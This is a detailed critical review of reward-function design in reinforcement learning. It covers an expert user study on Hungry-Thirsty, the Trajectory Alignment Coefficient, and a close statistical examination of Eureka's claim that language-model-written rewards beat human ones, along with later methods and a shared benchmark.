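Booth and colleagues found an even stronger dependence on the training setup in Hungry-Thirsty, a grid world with food and water. They ranked 5,196 rewards by the task score of the agents trained on them, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.07 between the two rankings, so the ranking under one discount factor was almost no help in predicting the ranking under the other. They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that people had written, and the correlations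 between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward gave a score of 232,055 with DDQN and only 107 with A2C.

### What experts do in an hour

The 107 rewards came from a user study. Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, to train the best agent they could for Hungry-Thirsty. Each had an hour to choose an algorithm, its hyperparameters and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The ten best would receive a $10 bonus.

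More than half of the participants (53%) submitted a reward that was wrong for at least some layouts of the grid, meaning that even a perfect learner would have scored less with it than with the task score as its reward. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat. An agent that keeps drinking collects 0.3 on every step, whereas an agent that walks to the food may become thirsty on the way and lose 1 per step until it gets back to the water. Each number seems sensible as a judgment of how good that situation is, and most participants (83%) chose at least some of their numbers by ranking situations from best to worst. Only 30% remarked on how rewards add up over time.

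Booth and colleagues also tested whether participants had fitted their reward to one algorithm. They trained agents with three standard algorithms on every reward that each participant had tried. They called a final choice overfit if another of the participant's rewards beat it by at least 20,000 points with at least one algorithm. By this test, 15 of 22 eligible participants (68%) had overfit. The threshold is fairly low, since 20,000 points over 5,000 training episodes is only four extra steps without hunger per 200-step episode. But some differences were much larger. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN for one that scored 1,031.

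These results support reward learning in one respect, because they show that experts make serious mistakes even with four numbers and a tiny grid. They also show how little work can go into a "human" baseline. The participants tried about four different rewards on average, in an hour, on an unfamiliar task. Almost all of them added shaping, although every available algorithm could have learned from the task score alone. Benchmark designers probably spend longer, but most of them probably also work by trial and error, like the practitioners in Booth and colleagues' survey. A reward designed this way may be partly fitted to the algorithm its designer was using.

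### Judging a reward without training on it

Part of the difficulty is that each trial requires a policy training. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a cheaper check, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of recorded behaviours, and the coefficient measures how well the reward's returns agree with the person's choices:

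$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}.$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number that tie only for the person. The result lies between −1 and 1.

In the paper's example, a reward gives a car 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time earns 4 on average, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car, though most people would prefer the parked car. The three outcomes and this 90/10 mix form six pairs. The reward ranks five of them as most people would and one the opposite way, so the coefficient is $(5 - 1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

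To test the coefficient, the researchers asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a plot of the rankings. Guessing would give 50%. The gain is large, but the ranking presented as a person's preferences was computed from the task score, so the coefficient gave participants indirect information about the score that defined the right answer.

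Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) followed up with human judgments and a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 practitioners to set all eight weights of LunarLander's reward from scratch. The practitioners could see how their weights scored pairs of recorded landings that an expert had compared, but could not train a policy. The researchers then trained agents on each final reward and counted how often the agents touched down on the pad.

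| Reward | Average landing success |
|---|---|
| Five practitioners without the coefficient | 0.20 |
| Six practitioners with the coefficient | 0.63 |
| Learned from 148 human comparisons, standard method | 0.50 |
| Learned from the same comparisons, new method | 0.70 |
| Shipped reward | 1.00 |

Success rates followed an all-or-nothing pattern that the averages do not show. Without the coefficient, four practitioners produced rewards that led to no successful landings, and the fifth produced one with 99% success. With the coefficient, three of the six practitioners reached at least 99%. A high coefficient did not guarantee success. One participant's reward had a coefficient of 0.68 and never led to a successful landing, while another's had 0.62 and always did. Participants adjusted their weights about 50 times without the coefficient and 44 times with it, so tuning still took many adjustments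 when the coefficient was available.

One learned reward in the same paper is effectively a retuned hand-designed one. In the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, the researchers kept the default reward and learned only the weight on progress along the track, from 1,429 comparisons based on lap times. Their method raised the weight from 1.0 to 7.0, which cut the average lap time from 276.0 to 270.7 seconds, a significant improvement over six seeds. The standard method lowered the weight to 0.5 and made the car slower. A person could have tuned this single weight by trying a few larger values, but the evaluation includes no such sweep. The result is therefore only weak evidence that learning the weight beats tuning it, though it is good evidence that the new method uses the comparisons better than the standard one.

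### The case for using the shipped reward as it is

The LunarLander study also provides the best argument for leaving shipped rewards alone. The shipped weights did far better than the practitioners' average and both learning methods. Someone evidently tuned those weights well, though nobody recorded how many training runs it took. The practitioners were unusually handicapped because they could not train any agents, but the gap is still a reason not to assume that every shipped reward was designed carelessly.

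Language models do not reliably beat these rewards either. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), the best rewards from the search outperformed the originals on a set of tasks, but the average result was worse than the originals. The search also did not consistently find a better reward for Humanoid.

Shipped rewards are also what most practitioners start from, so a method that improves on them is useful even if someone could have matched it by tuning the rewards by hand. And a shared baseline lets readers compare papers, as long as it stays the same. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found that a second set of hand-designed rewards had replaced the first in Meta-World, and that researchers had gone on comparing results across the two. McLean and colleagues used ten seeds to rerun several algorithms that train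 one agent on ten tasks at once. When they switched from the old rewards to the new ones, PaCo's success rate rose from 26.2% to 73.6%, and SM's rose from 71.4% to 84.9%.

The new rewards are also hand-designed, so this is another measure of how much a person can gain by revising a reward. Some of the gain probably occurs only when training on many tasks together, because the new rewards put all the tasks on a similar scale.

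Another defence of comparing against an untuned reward is that tuning can use information unavailable to the learning method. Dierkes and colleagues' optimiser received the task score after every candidate, and the researchers judged the winner by the same score. A reward learned from a few hundred human comparisons is fitted without that score. If the tuned reward wins, the reason may be that the search used a direct measure of success, which is often unavailable outside a benchmark. The untuned shipped reward can therefore be the more relevant baseline for a method meant for tasks without a measurable score.

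This defence does not cover methods that use the task score to choose among their own candidates. Some of these methods also tune weights. In Yang, Zhou and colleagues' *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025), a language model proposes the terms of a reward, and a numerical optimiser then adjusts their weights by training agents and measuring the results. Tuning the shipped hand-designed terms with the same optimiser and the same number of trainings would use no information that the language model's method lacks.

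## Eureka's claim to beat expert-written rewards

The best-known claim that a language model can write better rewards than people comes from *Eureka*, which guides its search with the task score. Ma and colleagues reported that its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. They trained policies several times with each final reward, both Eureka's and the experts', and the advantage is statistically significant across the 20 hardest tasks taken together. Eureka's rewards therefore did train better policies than the human-written ones on many tasks. But Eureka could try up to 400 rewards per task and was compared with only one human-written reward, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the model's skill at design.

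### How the search works

One run of Eureka goes through these steps:

1. A script extracts the part of the environment's source code that defines what the agent observes. GPT-4 receives this code, a short task description such as "to make the ant run forward as fast as possible", and general advice on writing rewards. It does not see the shipped reward.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently of one another. Some of them crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
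3. The system trains one policy on each reward with PPO and records its task score.
4. GPT-4 receives the code of the best candidate together with a "reward reflection", a list of the values that each term of the reward and the task score took during training. It then writes 16 revisions.
5. After five rounds, the run returns the candidate with the highest task score from any round.

In one example, a simulated humanoid had to run as fast as possible. The reflection showed that the reward's speed term had risen from about 1 to 204 during training while its posture term had stayed near 3.3, so posture hardly influenced the agent. GPT-4 made the speed term grow more slowly and added a penalty for effort, and the task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. A person tuning a reward by trial and error would do much the same.

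Both the reflection and the repeated rounds contribute to Eureka's results. When Ma and colleagues reduced the feedback to the task score alone, the average normalised score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. Writing 32 candidates at once also gave worse results than two rounds of 16. On average, the best of the 16 rewards GPT-4 wrote in each run's first round produced worse policies than the shipped rewards did, and Eureka overtook the shipped rewards only in later rounds.

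### What the 83% and the 52% count

Nine of the tasks come with the simulator Isaac Gym, and include balancing a pole, walking, running and turning an object in a robot hand. The other 20 come from a benchmark called Dexterity, in which two robot hands pass objects, open bottles or pour from a kettle. In the results section, Ma and colleagues write that Eureka "exceeds or performs on par" with the human rewards on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks. That makes 24 of 29, or 83%, so the "outperforms" in the abstract seems to include ties. Some ties are likely because the score on the pole task, for example, is how long the pole stays up, and two competent rewards would both reach the maximum.

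The 52% depends on a measure called the human normalised score, which puts tasks with different units on one scale:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{Method} - \text{Sparse}}{|\text{Human} - \text{Sparse}|}.$$

Each name stands for the task score of policies trained on that reward, and "Sparse" means training directly on the task score. If the shipped reward beats the sparse one, a new reward gets 0 for matching the sparse reward and 1 for matching the shipped one.

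The measure becomes unstable when Human and Sparse are close. Suppose the sparse reward leads to a task score of 1.0, the shipped reward to 1.1 and the new reward to 1.6. The human normalised score is 0.6 divided by 0.1, or 6.0, although the new reward's task score is only 45% higher than the shipped reward's. If slightly less favourable seeds had lowered the shipped reward's score to 1.05, the normalised score would be 12. The absolute value in the denominator causes another problem. If the shipped reward scored 0.9, its normalised score would be −1, and a new reward that beat it by scoring 1.0 would get 0, which looks like a failure.

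This instability occurred in practice. On FrankaCabinet, where a robot arm has to open a cabinet, one Eureka reward got a normalised score of 11.98. The task score is a success rate, so the numerator is at most 1, and the Human and Sparse scores must have been within about 0.083 of each other. The shipped reward was therefore a weak baseline on this task, because policies trained on it either rarely opened the cabinet or opened it only slightly more often than policies trained on the sparse reward.

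Ma and colleagues knew about such outliers and limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. The reported 52% improvement is presumably an average limited score of 1.52. Scores of 3 on eight tasks and 1 (parity) on the other 21 would give an average improvement of 55%, so the figure does not mean that performance on a typical task rose by half.

### Four hundred candidates against one

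One run of Eureka trains up to 80 policies, in five rounds of 16 candidates. Ma and colleagues did five independent runs per task, training up to 400 policies in total. Their headline results use the best of the five runs. They explain this in an appendix about a side experiment, where they report the average over the runs instead of "the max (the metric used in all other experiments)".

The comparison used a single version of the human reward, as shipped. Its designers probably tried several versions too, but the number is unknown, and counting the reward as a single attempt would be unfair to Eureka. However, nobody refined the human reward for the task score and training setup used in this comparison.

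Ma and colleagues were more careful with another baseline, L2R, which uses a language model to fill in reward templates. L2R received five runs of 16 candidates with no revisions, a smaller budget than Eureka's, so they also compared the two after Eureka's first round, when both had tried equally many rewards. Eureka still did better. They made no such comparison for the human reward. When they replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5, Eureka still matched or exceeded the human rewards on most Isaac tasks. This could mean that the search accounts for much of Eureka's performance, or that many of the human rewards were easy to match.

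Eureka also chose its candidates by the same score used in the final comparison, whereas the human rewards had additional aims. On Ant and Humanoid, the task score is forward speed. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a paper on more efficient ways to choose among candidate rewards, lists the terms of the shipped reward for these tasks, which include progress, staying upright, facing the target, and using little effort. The best Humanoid reward from its own search has a single term, which grows exponentially with speed towards the target. As on HalfCheetah, the shipped reward is at a disadvantage because it has other aims and the comparison counts only speed.

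People may not agree that the faster runner is better. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues had a person guide the revisions with written comments on the humanoid's gait. The resulting agent ran at 5.58, compared with 7.53 for the best agent from the ordinary search. They showed videos of both to 20 students outside the project, and 15 preferred the slower, steadier one. The students compared only this pair of policies. They did not see the policy trained on the shipped reward, which would have been the most relevant comparison for the claim about experts.

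The researchers' scoring method may also have helped Eureka a little. They trained five policies on each final reward, saved each policy at ten points during training, and averaged the five policies' highest scores. They scored Eureka's rewards and the human ones the same way, but taking the highest score favours rewards whose training fluctuates more. If a policy's success rate varies around 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten independent checkpoints will average about 75%. With a standard deviation of 2 points, it will average about 63%. The real effect is probably smaller than in this example, because successive checkpoints of one policy are not independent. Ma and colleagues observed that training on the Dexterity tasks was less smooth with Eureka's rewards than with the human ones, but they don't report how much this affected the scores.

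### How much of a winner's lead is luck

Each Eureka run trains one policy on each of 80 candidate rewards, so luck can account for much of the winner's score. Suppose all 80 rewards are equally good, with an average success rate of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between trainings. The highest of 80 such results is on average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will appear to succeed about 74% of the time, but new policies trained on it will average 50%.

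Ma and colleagues retrained each final reward five times, so their reported scores do not contain this illusion, though a smaller version of it may remain. Their description leaves it unclear whether they chose the best of the five search runs by the scores from the search or by the retrained scores they report. If they used the retrained scores and the five rewards were equally good, the highest average over five retrainings would exceed the true value by about 5 points in the same example.

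More of the winner's lead survives retraining when the candidates differ more in true quality. Suppose the 80 rewards differ in true quality, also with a standard deviation of 10 points. The winner will score about 84% in the search. Half of its 34-point lead over the average is luck, which retraining removes, and the other half is real, so the retrained policies will succeed about 67% of the time. If a person whose rewards are equally good on average writes only one, policies trained on it will succeed about 50% of the time. The search then wins by 17 points even though the person and the model are equally skilled.

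Candidate rewards differ widely in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained policies on 96 rewards that GPT-4 had written for Ant, with five seeds each. The best reward led to an average task score of 10.24, with a margin of error of 0.36, and many others led to less than half that. Most of the gain from searching on this task is therefore real improvement, and anyone allowed to test many rewards could expect a similar benefit.

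For some of Eureka's revisions, a higher score is weak evidence of good reasoning. To discourage fast spinning by ShadowHand, a robot hand that turns an object, GPT-4 added a penalty, and the score rose from 9.29 to 10.43. According to the published code, the penalty is close to 1 when the spinning speed is just above the threshold of 5, but it falls to 0.37 at 5.1 and below 0.01 at 5.5, so fast spinning incurs almost no penalty. The rest of the reward stayed the same, and each score comes from one training run, so much of the increase may be chance.

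Ma and colleagues also argue that Eureka discovers new design principles, because some of its successful rewards correlate negatively with the human ones. One of these, again for ShadowHand, got a normalised score of 1.45, but its code appears to contain an error. The simulator can represent any orientation by either of two sets of numbers with opposite signs. When the object is in the target position, the orientation term is about 1.65 with one set but only 1 with the other, which is no more than it gives an object turned 180 degrees away. The reward evidently works well enough in training, but Eureka selects rewards by task score and keeps whatever works, so this one is weak evidence of a design principle.

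### How expert the expert rewards were

One important condition favoured the human-written rewards. Ma and colleagues ran Eureka with the benchmarks' existing PPO hyperparameters unchanged, and people had tuned these to work well with those rewards. Zhang and colleagues confirm this for the Isaac tasks, describing the human rewards as constructed so that PPO performs well with the given settings. They consider the resulting policy a reasonable stand-in for the best possible one, although some of their searches found better policies.

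Eureka's advantage over expert-written rewards is smaller than it seems, because Eureka could select rewards that suited the RL algorithm's fixed settings. In the first version of the Eureka paper, Ma and colleagues present this as a benefit of reward reflection, which they say helps produce rewards that "better synergize with the fixed RL algorithm".

Ma and colleagues describe the shipped rewards as the result of expert-level reward engineering because active researchers wrote them. *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes a more modest claim about the rewards for the 20 Dexterity tasks. It explains that the researchers kept the reward structure as uniform as possible across tasks, partly because multi-task learning research requires it, and tried to avoid shaping each reward by hand as long as the agent could learn. This is sensible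 for a benchmark, but it means that more than two thirds of the "expert" rewards in Eureka's comparison were not optimised for their individual tasks.

The Kettle task shows what this can lead to. One hand has to take a kettle and the other a bucket, and the spout must come within 5 centimetres of the bucket. The shipped reward is

$$r = 1 - D_K - D_B + u, \qquad u = \begin{cases} 0.5 - 2d & \text{if } D_K < 0.7 \text{ and } D_B < 0.7,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

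$D_K$ is the sum of the distances from one hand's five fingertips to the kettle's handle, $D_B$ is the same for the other hand and the bucket, and $d$ is the distance between spout and bucket. The term $u$ is supposed to encourage pouring, but it is negative whenever $d$ is above 0.25. If the spout is 0.4 away from the bucket when the second hand comes within reach, the reward suddenly drops by 0.3, which the agent can avoid by keeping one hand away.

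The published training log fits this explanation. For most of the training, $D_B$ averaged about 0.85, just outside the limit, and the agent almost never succeeded. Replacing the 0.5 with 1 would remove the drop for any spout within 0.5 of the bucket. A person who read the log might have found this change in an afternoon, and a search over the reward's constants could have found it even if nobody understood the problem.

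Ma and colleagues' own results show that the human rewards left much room for improvement. In a separate experiment on several Dexterity tasks, they gave Eureka the human reward as its first candidate to revise. On Kettle, the success rate rose from 11% with the human reward to 91% with the best reward after one round of revision. On every task they selected, starting from the human reward worked better than using it unchanged or running the ordinary search from scratch. They suggest that people know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them into a reward.

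That interpretation is plausible, and the experiment makes a good case for using a language model as an assistant. But it also weakens the headline comparison, because the human rewards could still be improved and contained useful information that Eureka did not find on its own. The same pattern would appear if the human designers could combine the quantities well but had stopped early.

Separating these explanations requires a retuned baseline, here a search over the human reward's own constants with Eureka's budget. The shipped reward for ShadowHand has few of them. As Zhang and colleagues write it, the reward is

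$$r = -10\,r_{\text{dist}} + \frac{1}{|\theta| + 0.1} - 0.0002\, r_{\text{act}},$$

where $r_{\text{dist}}$ is the object's distance from its target position, $\theta$ is the error in its orientation, and $r_{\text{act}}$ measures how large the actions are. An optimiser could vary the three weights and the 0.1, train 80 policies per run, choose by the task score, and keep the best of five runs. The *Eureka* paper has no such control. L2R comes closest, because its templates use the human reward's terms where possible, but it gives all of them equal weight.

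The outcome is hard to predict, since the gains from retuning weights alone have varied widely. Ma and colleagues also tested Eureka on a Humanoid task in another simulator, MuJoCo, where it reached a speed of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the official reward. This 30% gain lies between the two that Dierkes and colleagues obtained on Humanoid by tuning only the weights, which were 6% with PPO and 61% with SAC.

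The paper's most striking demonstration, a robot hand that spins a pen between its fingers, includes no comparison with a human-written reward. Ma and colleagues present it as a task that manual reward engineering could not solve before. They first trained the hand to turn the pen to random orientations and then to follow the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. With the same Eureka reward but without the first stage, the hand did not complete a single spin. The environment is the ShadowHand task with a pen in place of a cube, so training with that task's shipped reward in the same two stages was an obvious baseline. The researchers compared only training schedules, all of them with Eureka's reward.

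### Cheaper selection and a re-run with mixed results

Eureka completes a full training run for every candidate reward, even those that fail from the start. Zhang and colleagues' method, ORSO, treats the choice among candidates as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines while paying for every try. Each candidate has its own policy. At each step, ORSO picks one candidate, trains its policy further for about a hundredth of a full run, and measures the task score. Candidates that score well get more training, but the others still get occasional turns because some rewards start slowly and end up ahead.

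The researchers tested ORSO on six Isaac tasks with budgets equal to 5, 10 or 15 full trainings. At the largest budget, its average task score was 56% higher than that of a simple search that trains each candidate to the end. With budgets of 10 or 15, it beat the human rewards shipped with the tasks on average. A search therefore doesn't need 400 full trainings to compete with the human rewards on these tasks, and the difference in budget can be much smaller than in the original comparison. But the selection rule mattered. In a larger test on Ant with 48 or 96 candidates, several rules that committed early to one candidate did not beat the human reward on average.

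ORSO would also reduce the compute needed for the missing control. It can choose among candidates from any source, and Zhang and colleagues mention randomly drawn weights for a fixed set of terms. But in their experiments GPT-4 wrote all the candidates, and the human reward was again used as shipped.

A re-run from November 2025 shows how much Eureka's results depend on keeping the best of several searches. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* introduces LEARN-Opt, a method like Eureka that works from written descriptions instead of source code. A language model also creates the measures LEARN-Opt uses to choose among candidates, so the search doesn't need a task score. The researchers ran both methods ten times on each of five tasks, with five rounds of eight candidates per run. They then trained policies on each resulting reward with four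 new seeds.

| Task (measure) | Shipped reward | Eureka, average of ten runs | Eureka, best run | LEARN-Opt, average of ten runs | LEARN-Opt, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (error × 1,000, lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter (distance from goal, lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Ant (speed) | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid (speed) | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
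| Franka-Cabinet (share of time open) | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

Across the same ten searches, Eureka's best run beats the shipped reward on four of the five tasks, but its average run loses on all five. Someone who plans to run Eureka once should expect roughly the average result. The original paper keeps the best of several runs, which is closer to what the best-run column measures.

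Luck also inflates that column somewhat, because the researchers chose the best run using the same four trainings whose average they report. On Humanoid, Eureka's best run beats the shipped reward by 0.11, which is too small to count as a reliable improvement because the results of single trainings have a standard deviation of about 0.5.

On Franka-Cabinet, one of Eureka's rewards had received a normalised score of 11.98, but in the re-run Eureka failed almost completely. The researchers attribute this failure to the source code Eureka received, which did not contain enough information about the goal. LEARN-Opt's best run scored 0.52 against the shipped reward's 0.36. Both figures have standard deviations of about 0.35 over four seeds, so the difference could easily be chance, and a single comparison on this task could favour either reward.

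The re-run used a small, cheap model (gpt-4.1-nano), half as many candidates per round, a newer simulator and a different training algorithm, so it is not an exact replication. Stronger models may produce good rewards more reliably, so the averages should not count as an estimate of Eureka's best performance. The wide variation between runs is still a good reason to report all of them.

Later papers have made comparisons between language-model methods fairer but have not changed the human baseline. *RF-Agent* (2026), which organises the search for rewards as a tree, gives each search method the same total number of candidates. It also normalises by the shipped reward and averages the highest checkpoint scores over five seeds, much as Ma and colleagues did. Yang and colleagues reused the human results from the *Eureka* paper. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tests Eureka and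 several successors under a common protocol, but it mainly compares automated methods with one another.

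## Language-model reward design under one protocol

The papers that followed *Eureka* changed how the search chooses, revises or judges candidate rewards, and each reports some advantage over Eureka. Their results are hard to compare because every team used its own tasks, language model and budget. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested six of these methods under one protocol. Its benchmark, BIRD, gives much better evidence than the separate papers about which search works best, but almost no evidence about whether the resulting rewards are better than a person's.

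### What the successors report about their own methods

Eureka keeps only the best reward from each round, while *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas et al., 2025) keeps a population. GPT-4 produces new rewards by changing one term of an existing reward or combining terms from two. People compare pairs of videos of the trained agents, and their choices determine each reward's Elo rating, a scoring system used in chess. *RF-Agent* arranges all the rewards tried so far in a tree and uses a method from game-playing programs to decide which branch to extend.

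*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces CARD, which aims to reduce the number of policies trained during the search. CARD writes one reward at a time and first applies each revision to recordings of earlier attempts. If the reward ranks too few of the successful attempts above the failed ones, CARD revises it again without training a policy on it. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) introduces RDA, which removes the task score from the search. Instead, a vision-language model divides the task into steps, watches videos of each trained policy and rates how well it completed each step.

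| Method | Human-written baseline | Tasks | Policy trainings per search | Seeds | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve | Tuned reward for driving, shipped rewards for the other two tasks | 3 | 112 | 2 | Better than the baseline on all three |
| CARD | Expert-written rewards | 12 | At most 3 | 5 | Better on 3, at least comparable on 10 |
| RF-Agent | Shipped rewards | 17 | 80 or 512 | 5 | Average normalised score of 2.68 on seven tasks (shipped reward = 1) |
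| RDA | Shipped rewards | 16 | 20 or 40 | 3 | Success of 90% against 74% on tabletop tasks, 42% against 8% on humanoid tasks |

Only one of these baselines was tuned for the comparison. For the driving task, Hazra and colleagues built a reward from terms established in earlier work and searched a grid of weights for the combination that produced the best policy. They later trained new policies on the finished rewards in an unfamiliar landscape. The tuned reward scored 0.71, Eureka's 0.73, REvolve's 0.86 and a human driver 0.95. Eureka's advantage almost disappeared against the tuned baseline, but REvolve still led by 0.15. REvolve's result is the best evidence in the four papers that a language-model search can beat careful hand design.

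This evidence is still limited because Hazra and colleagues ran only two seeds. REvolve also used about 1,400 human comparisons, while the grid search used none. In each of REvolve's seven rounds, ten evaluators each judged 20 pairs of videos. In a second new environment with heavier traffic, REvolve's reward again did best of the three, but its car lasted an average of only 135 of the 1,000 steps, compared with 71 for the tuned reward's car.

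RF-Agent's average normalised score depends heavily on FrankaCabinet, the cabinet-opening task that also distorted Eureka's scores. Policies trained with the shipped reward succeed 11% of the time there, and those trained with the sparse reward 4%, so RF-Agent's 79% becomes a normalised score of 10.7. Without this task, RF-Agent's average falls from 2.68 to 1.34, and its lead over Eureka from 0.68 to about 0.15.

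The same experiments show that a search does not always beat the shipped rewards. The figures above are for rewards written by GPT-4o. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, Eureka averaged 0.63 and REvolve 0.67, both well below the shipped rewards. On three two-handed tasks where the shipped rewards already worked well, neither method reached half of the shipped rewards' success rate, even with 512 candidates.

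The number of attempts strongly affects RDA's results. On two representative tasks, Lee and colleagues varied the number of candidates in each of the five rounds. The average success rate rose from 20% with one candidate per round to 51% with two and 100% with eight. The comparison included only one version of the human-written reward, as in the *Eureka* paper.

### Fourteen methods in one framework

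*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* divides every method into the same five stages: writing rewards, checking them, training policies, evaluating the policies and selecting rewards for the next round. A short settings file records what a method does at each stage. Methods that make the same choice run the same code, so differences such as how two programs break ties can't affect the comparison. The framework covers 14 published methods, two of them in simplified form. The researchers compared six: Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, CARD, RDA and R\*. R\* extends Eureka by transplanting terms between stored rewards and refitting their constants.

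The 21 tasks come from four suites. Ten are Meta-World robot-arm tasks, and five are MuJoCo tasks such as running and balancing. Four are Assistax tasks in which a robot arm helps a person, for example by feeding them or scratching an itch, and two are walking and crawling in HumanoidBench. The researchers ran ten seeds per task on Meta-World and MuJoCo and five on the other suites. They ran CARD only on Meta-World and MuJoCo. Each seed is a complete search, so the results include the large variation between searches, which the *Eureka* results did not show because they kept only the best of five.

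Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, without access to the shipped ones. Each method's search trained 40 policies, in five rounds of eight candidates, except CARD's, which trained only four. This shared budget is closer to some methods' original designs than to others'. It is half the budget of a single original Eureka run, at most half of RF-Agent's original budget, and 40 trainings instead of 112 for REvolve, while RDA gets at least as many trainings as in its own paper. REvolve also ran without human evaluators, because the benchmark uses its automated version, and with three separate subpopulations instead of thirteen.

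All methods used the same learning algorithm within each suite. For Meta-World and MuJoCo, the researchers chose PPO with its library's default settings and a million steps per training run. They call this setup deliberately modest, because a stronger learner solves several of the Meta-World tasks under almost any reasonable reward, which would hide the differences between methods. The choice makes sense for a benchmark of reward design, but it probably also makes reward design look more important than it would be for someone with a better algorithm or more training time.

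Most of these searches still use the shipped reward. Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent and R\* select among their candidates by the return each policy earns under it, except on Meta-World, where they use the success rate. The language model is never given the shipped reward's code, but on 11 of the 21 tasks the choice among its candidates depends on a human-written reward. The researchers then compare the methods by task score, which on those 11 tasks is a different measure from the one used for selection.

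### REvolve's lead and the overlap among the rest

REvolve was the strongest of the six methods on every suite except HumanoidBench, where RDA did better. None of the other methods consistently beat another by more than the statistical uncertainty. These results conflict with *RF-Agent*, which found that RF-Agent clearly outperformed both Eureka and REvolve. They do not refute that finding, because the tasks and language models were different and halving the number of rounds may hurt a tree search more than other methods. But RF-Agent's advantage evidently does not carry over to every reasonable setup.

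RDA was less consistent on Assistax and HumanoidBench. The researchers suspect that its judge doesn't get enough information from video. A video shows whether a button has gone down, but not always whether a sponge is pressing on a patient with the right force.

CARD used about a tenth as many environment steps as the others and did worse, but by less than the gap in steps would suggest. Most of the benefit of searching therefore seems to come from the first few attempts, at least on the easier tasks. In one round of Eureka on a button-pressing task, the eight candidate rewards produced policies with success rates from 0% to 89%. When candidates vary that much, trying several helps a lot, whatever the method does with them afterwards.

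Later rounds also helped less. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums and revisions mainly adjust the weights. If so, much of the search after the first round is the weight tuning that Dierkes and colleagues did with a numerical optimiser. A reward written by a person could be tuned in the same way.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tested how much the feedback between rounds contributes by running Eureka on the ten Meta-World tasks with 80 candidates. Generating all 80 at once, without feedback, gave a success rate 0.01 higher than Eureka's original schedule of five rounds of 16 (95% confidence interval about 0 to 0.02). On the three hardest tasks, the difference was 0.04 (interval −0.02 to 0.10). With only 16 candidates in total, however, a single round did worse than several smaller ones on three tasks. Feedback therefore helped on hard tasks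 when there were few candidates, but a large enough batch did as well without it.

By contrast, Ma and colleagues found that 32 candidates written at once by GPT-4 did worse than two rounds of 16. Claude Opus 5 may write better first drafts, which would leave less for feedback to correct. Many of the Meta-World tasks are also easy enough that every schedule solves them.

### Four of thirty design choices clearly helped

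To find out what makes a method work, the researchers switched on 30 design choices one at a time in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever they applied. They used nine tasks and five seeds for each combination, and divided each change in task score by the standard deviation of the unmodified methods on that task. Some of the choices came from published methods and others were the researchers' own ideas. Four had a clearly positive effect:

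- **Keeping the policy from its best moment.** The method evaluates the policy from the point in training when it earned the most under the candidate reward, instead of the policy from the end.
- **Summarising the feedback.** The language model receives a summary of the evaluation instead of the raw details.
- **Ranking by task success.** The search selects candidates by whether their policies do the task.
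- **Remembering four exchanges.** The model sees its last four turns of work when it writes the next reward.

None of these changes involves an elaborate search. The first changes which policy represents a reward but leaves the reward as it was, so it is not a change to reward design. Someone training on a hand-designed reward could do the same, so any comparison with a human baseline should apply it to both sides.

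Several choices that their inventors considered important had no clear effect. These include giving the model the environment's source code, evolving separate subpopulations, as REvolve does, and giving feedback on each term of the reward, which is central to Eureka's reward reflection. REvolve's lead may therefore come from another part of the method, or from a combination of choices whose effect doesn't show when each is tested alone.

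Choices with no clear effect may still have helped, because the results varied widely between tasks and an average over nine of them would miss a modest improvement. Of the four successes in 30 attempts, one could be due to chance, since 95% confidence intervals would produce about 0.75 apparent improvements on average even if none of the choices had any effect.

### A simple recipe that came first

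The researchers then built their own method by combining simple choices. They started from RDA and tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks that the published methods had not already solved. The last configuration, ERA-U, beat RDA's success rate by 0.21 on these tasks, with a confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.32. It makes five changes to RDA:

- The model describes its design idea before writing the code.
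- The best-moment rule decides which policy the search evaluates.
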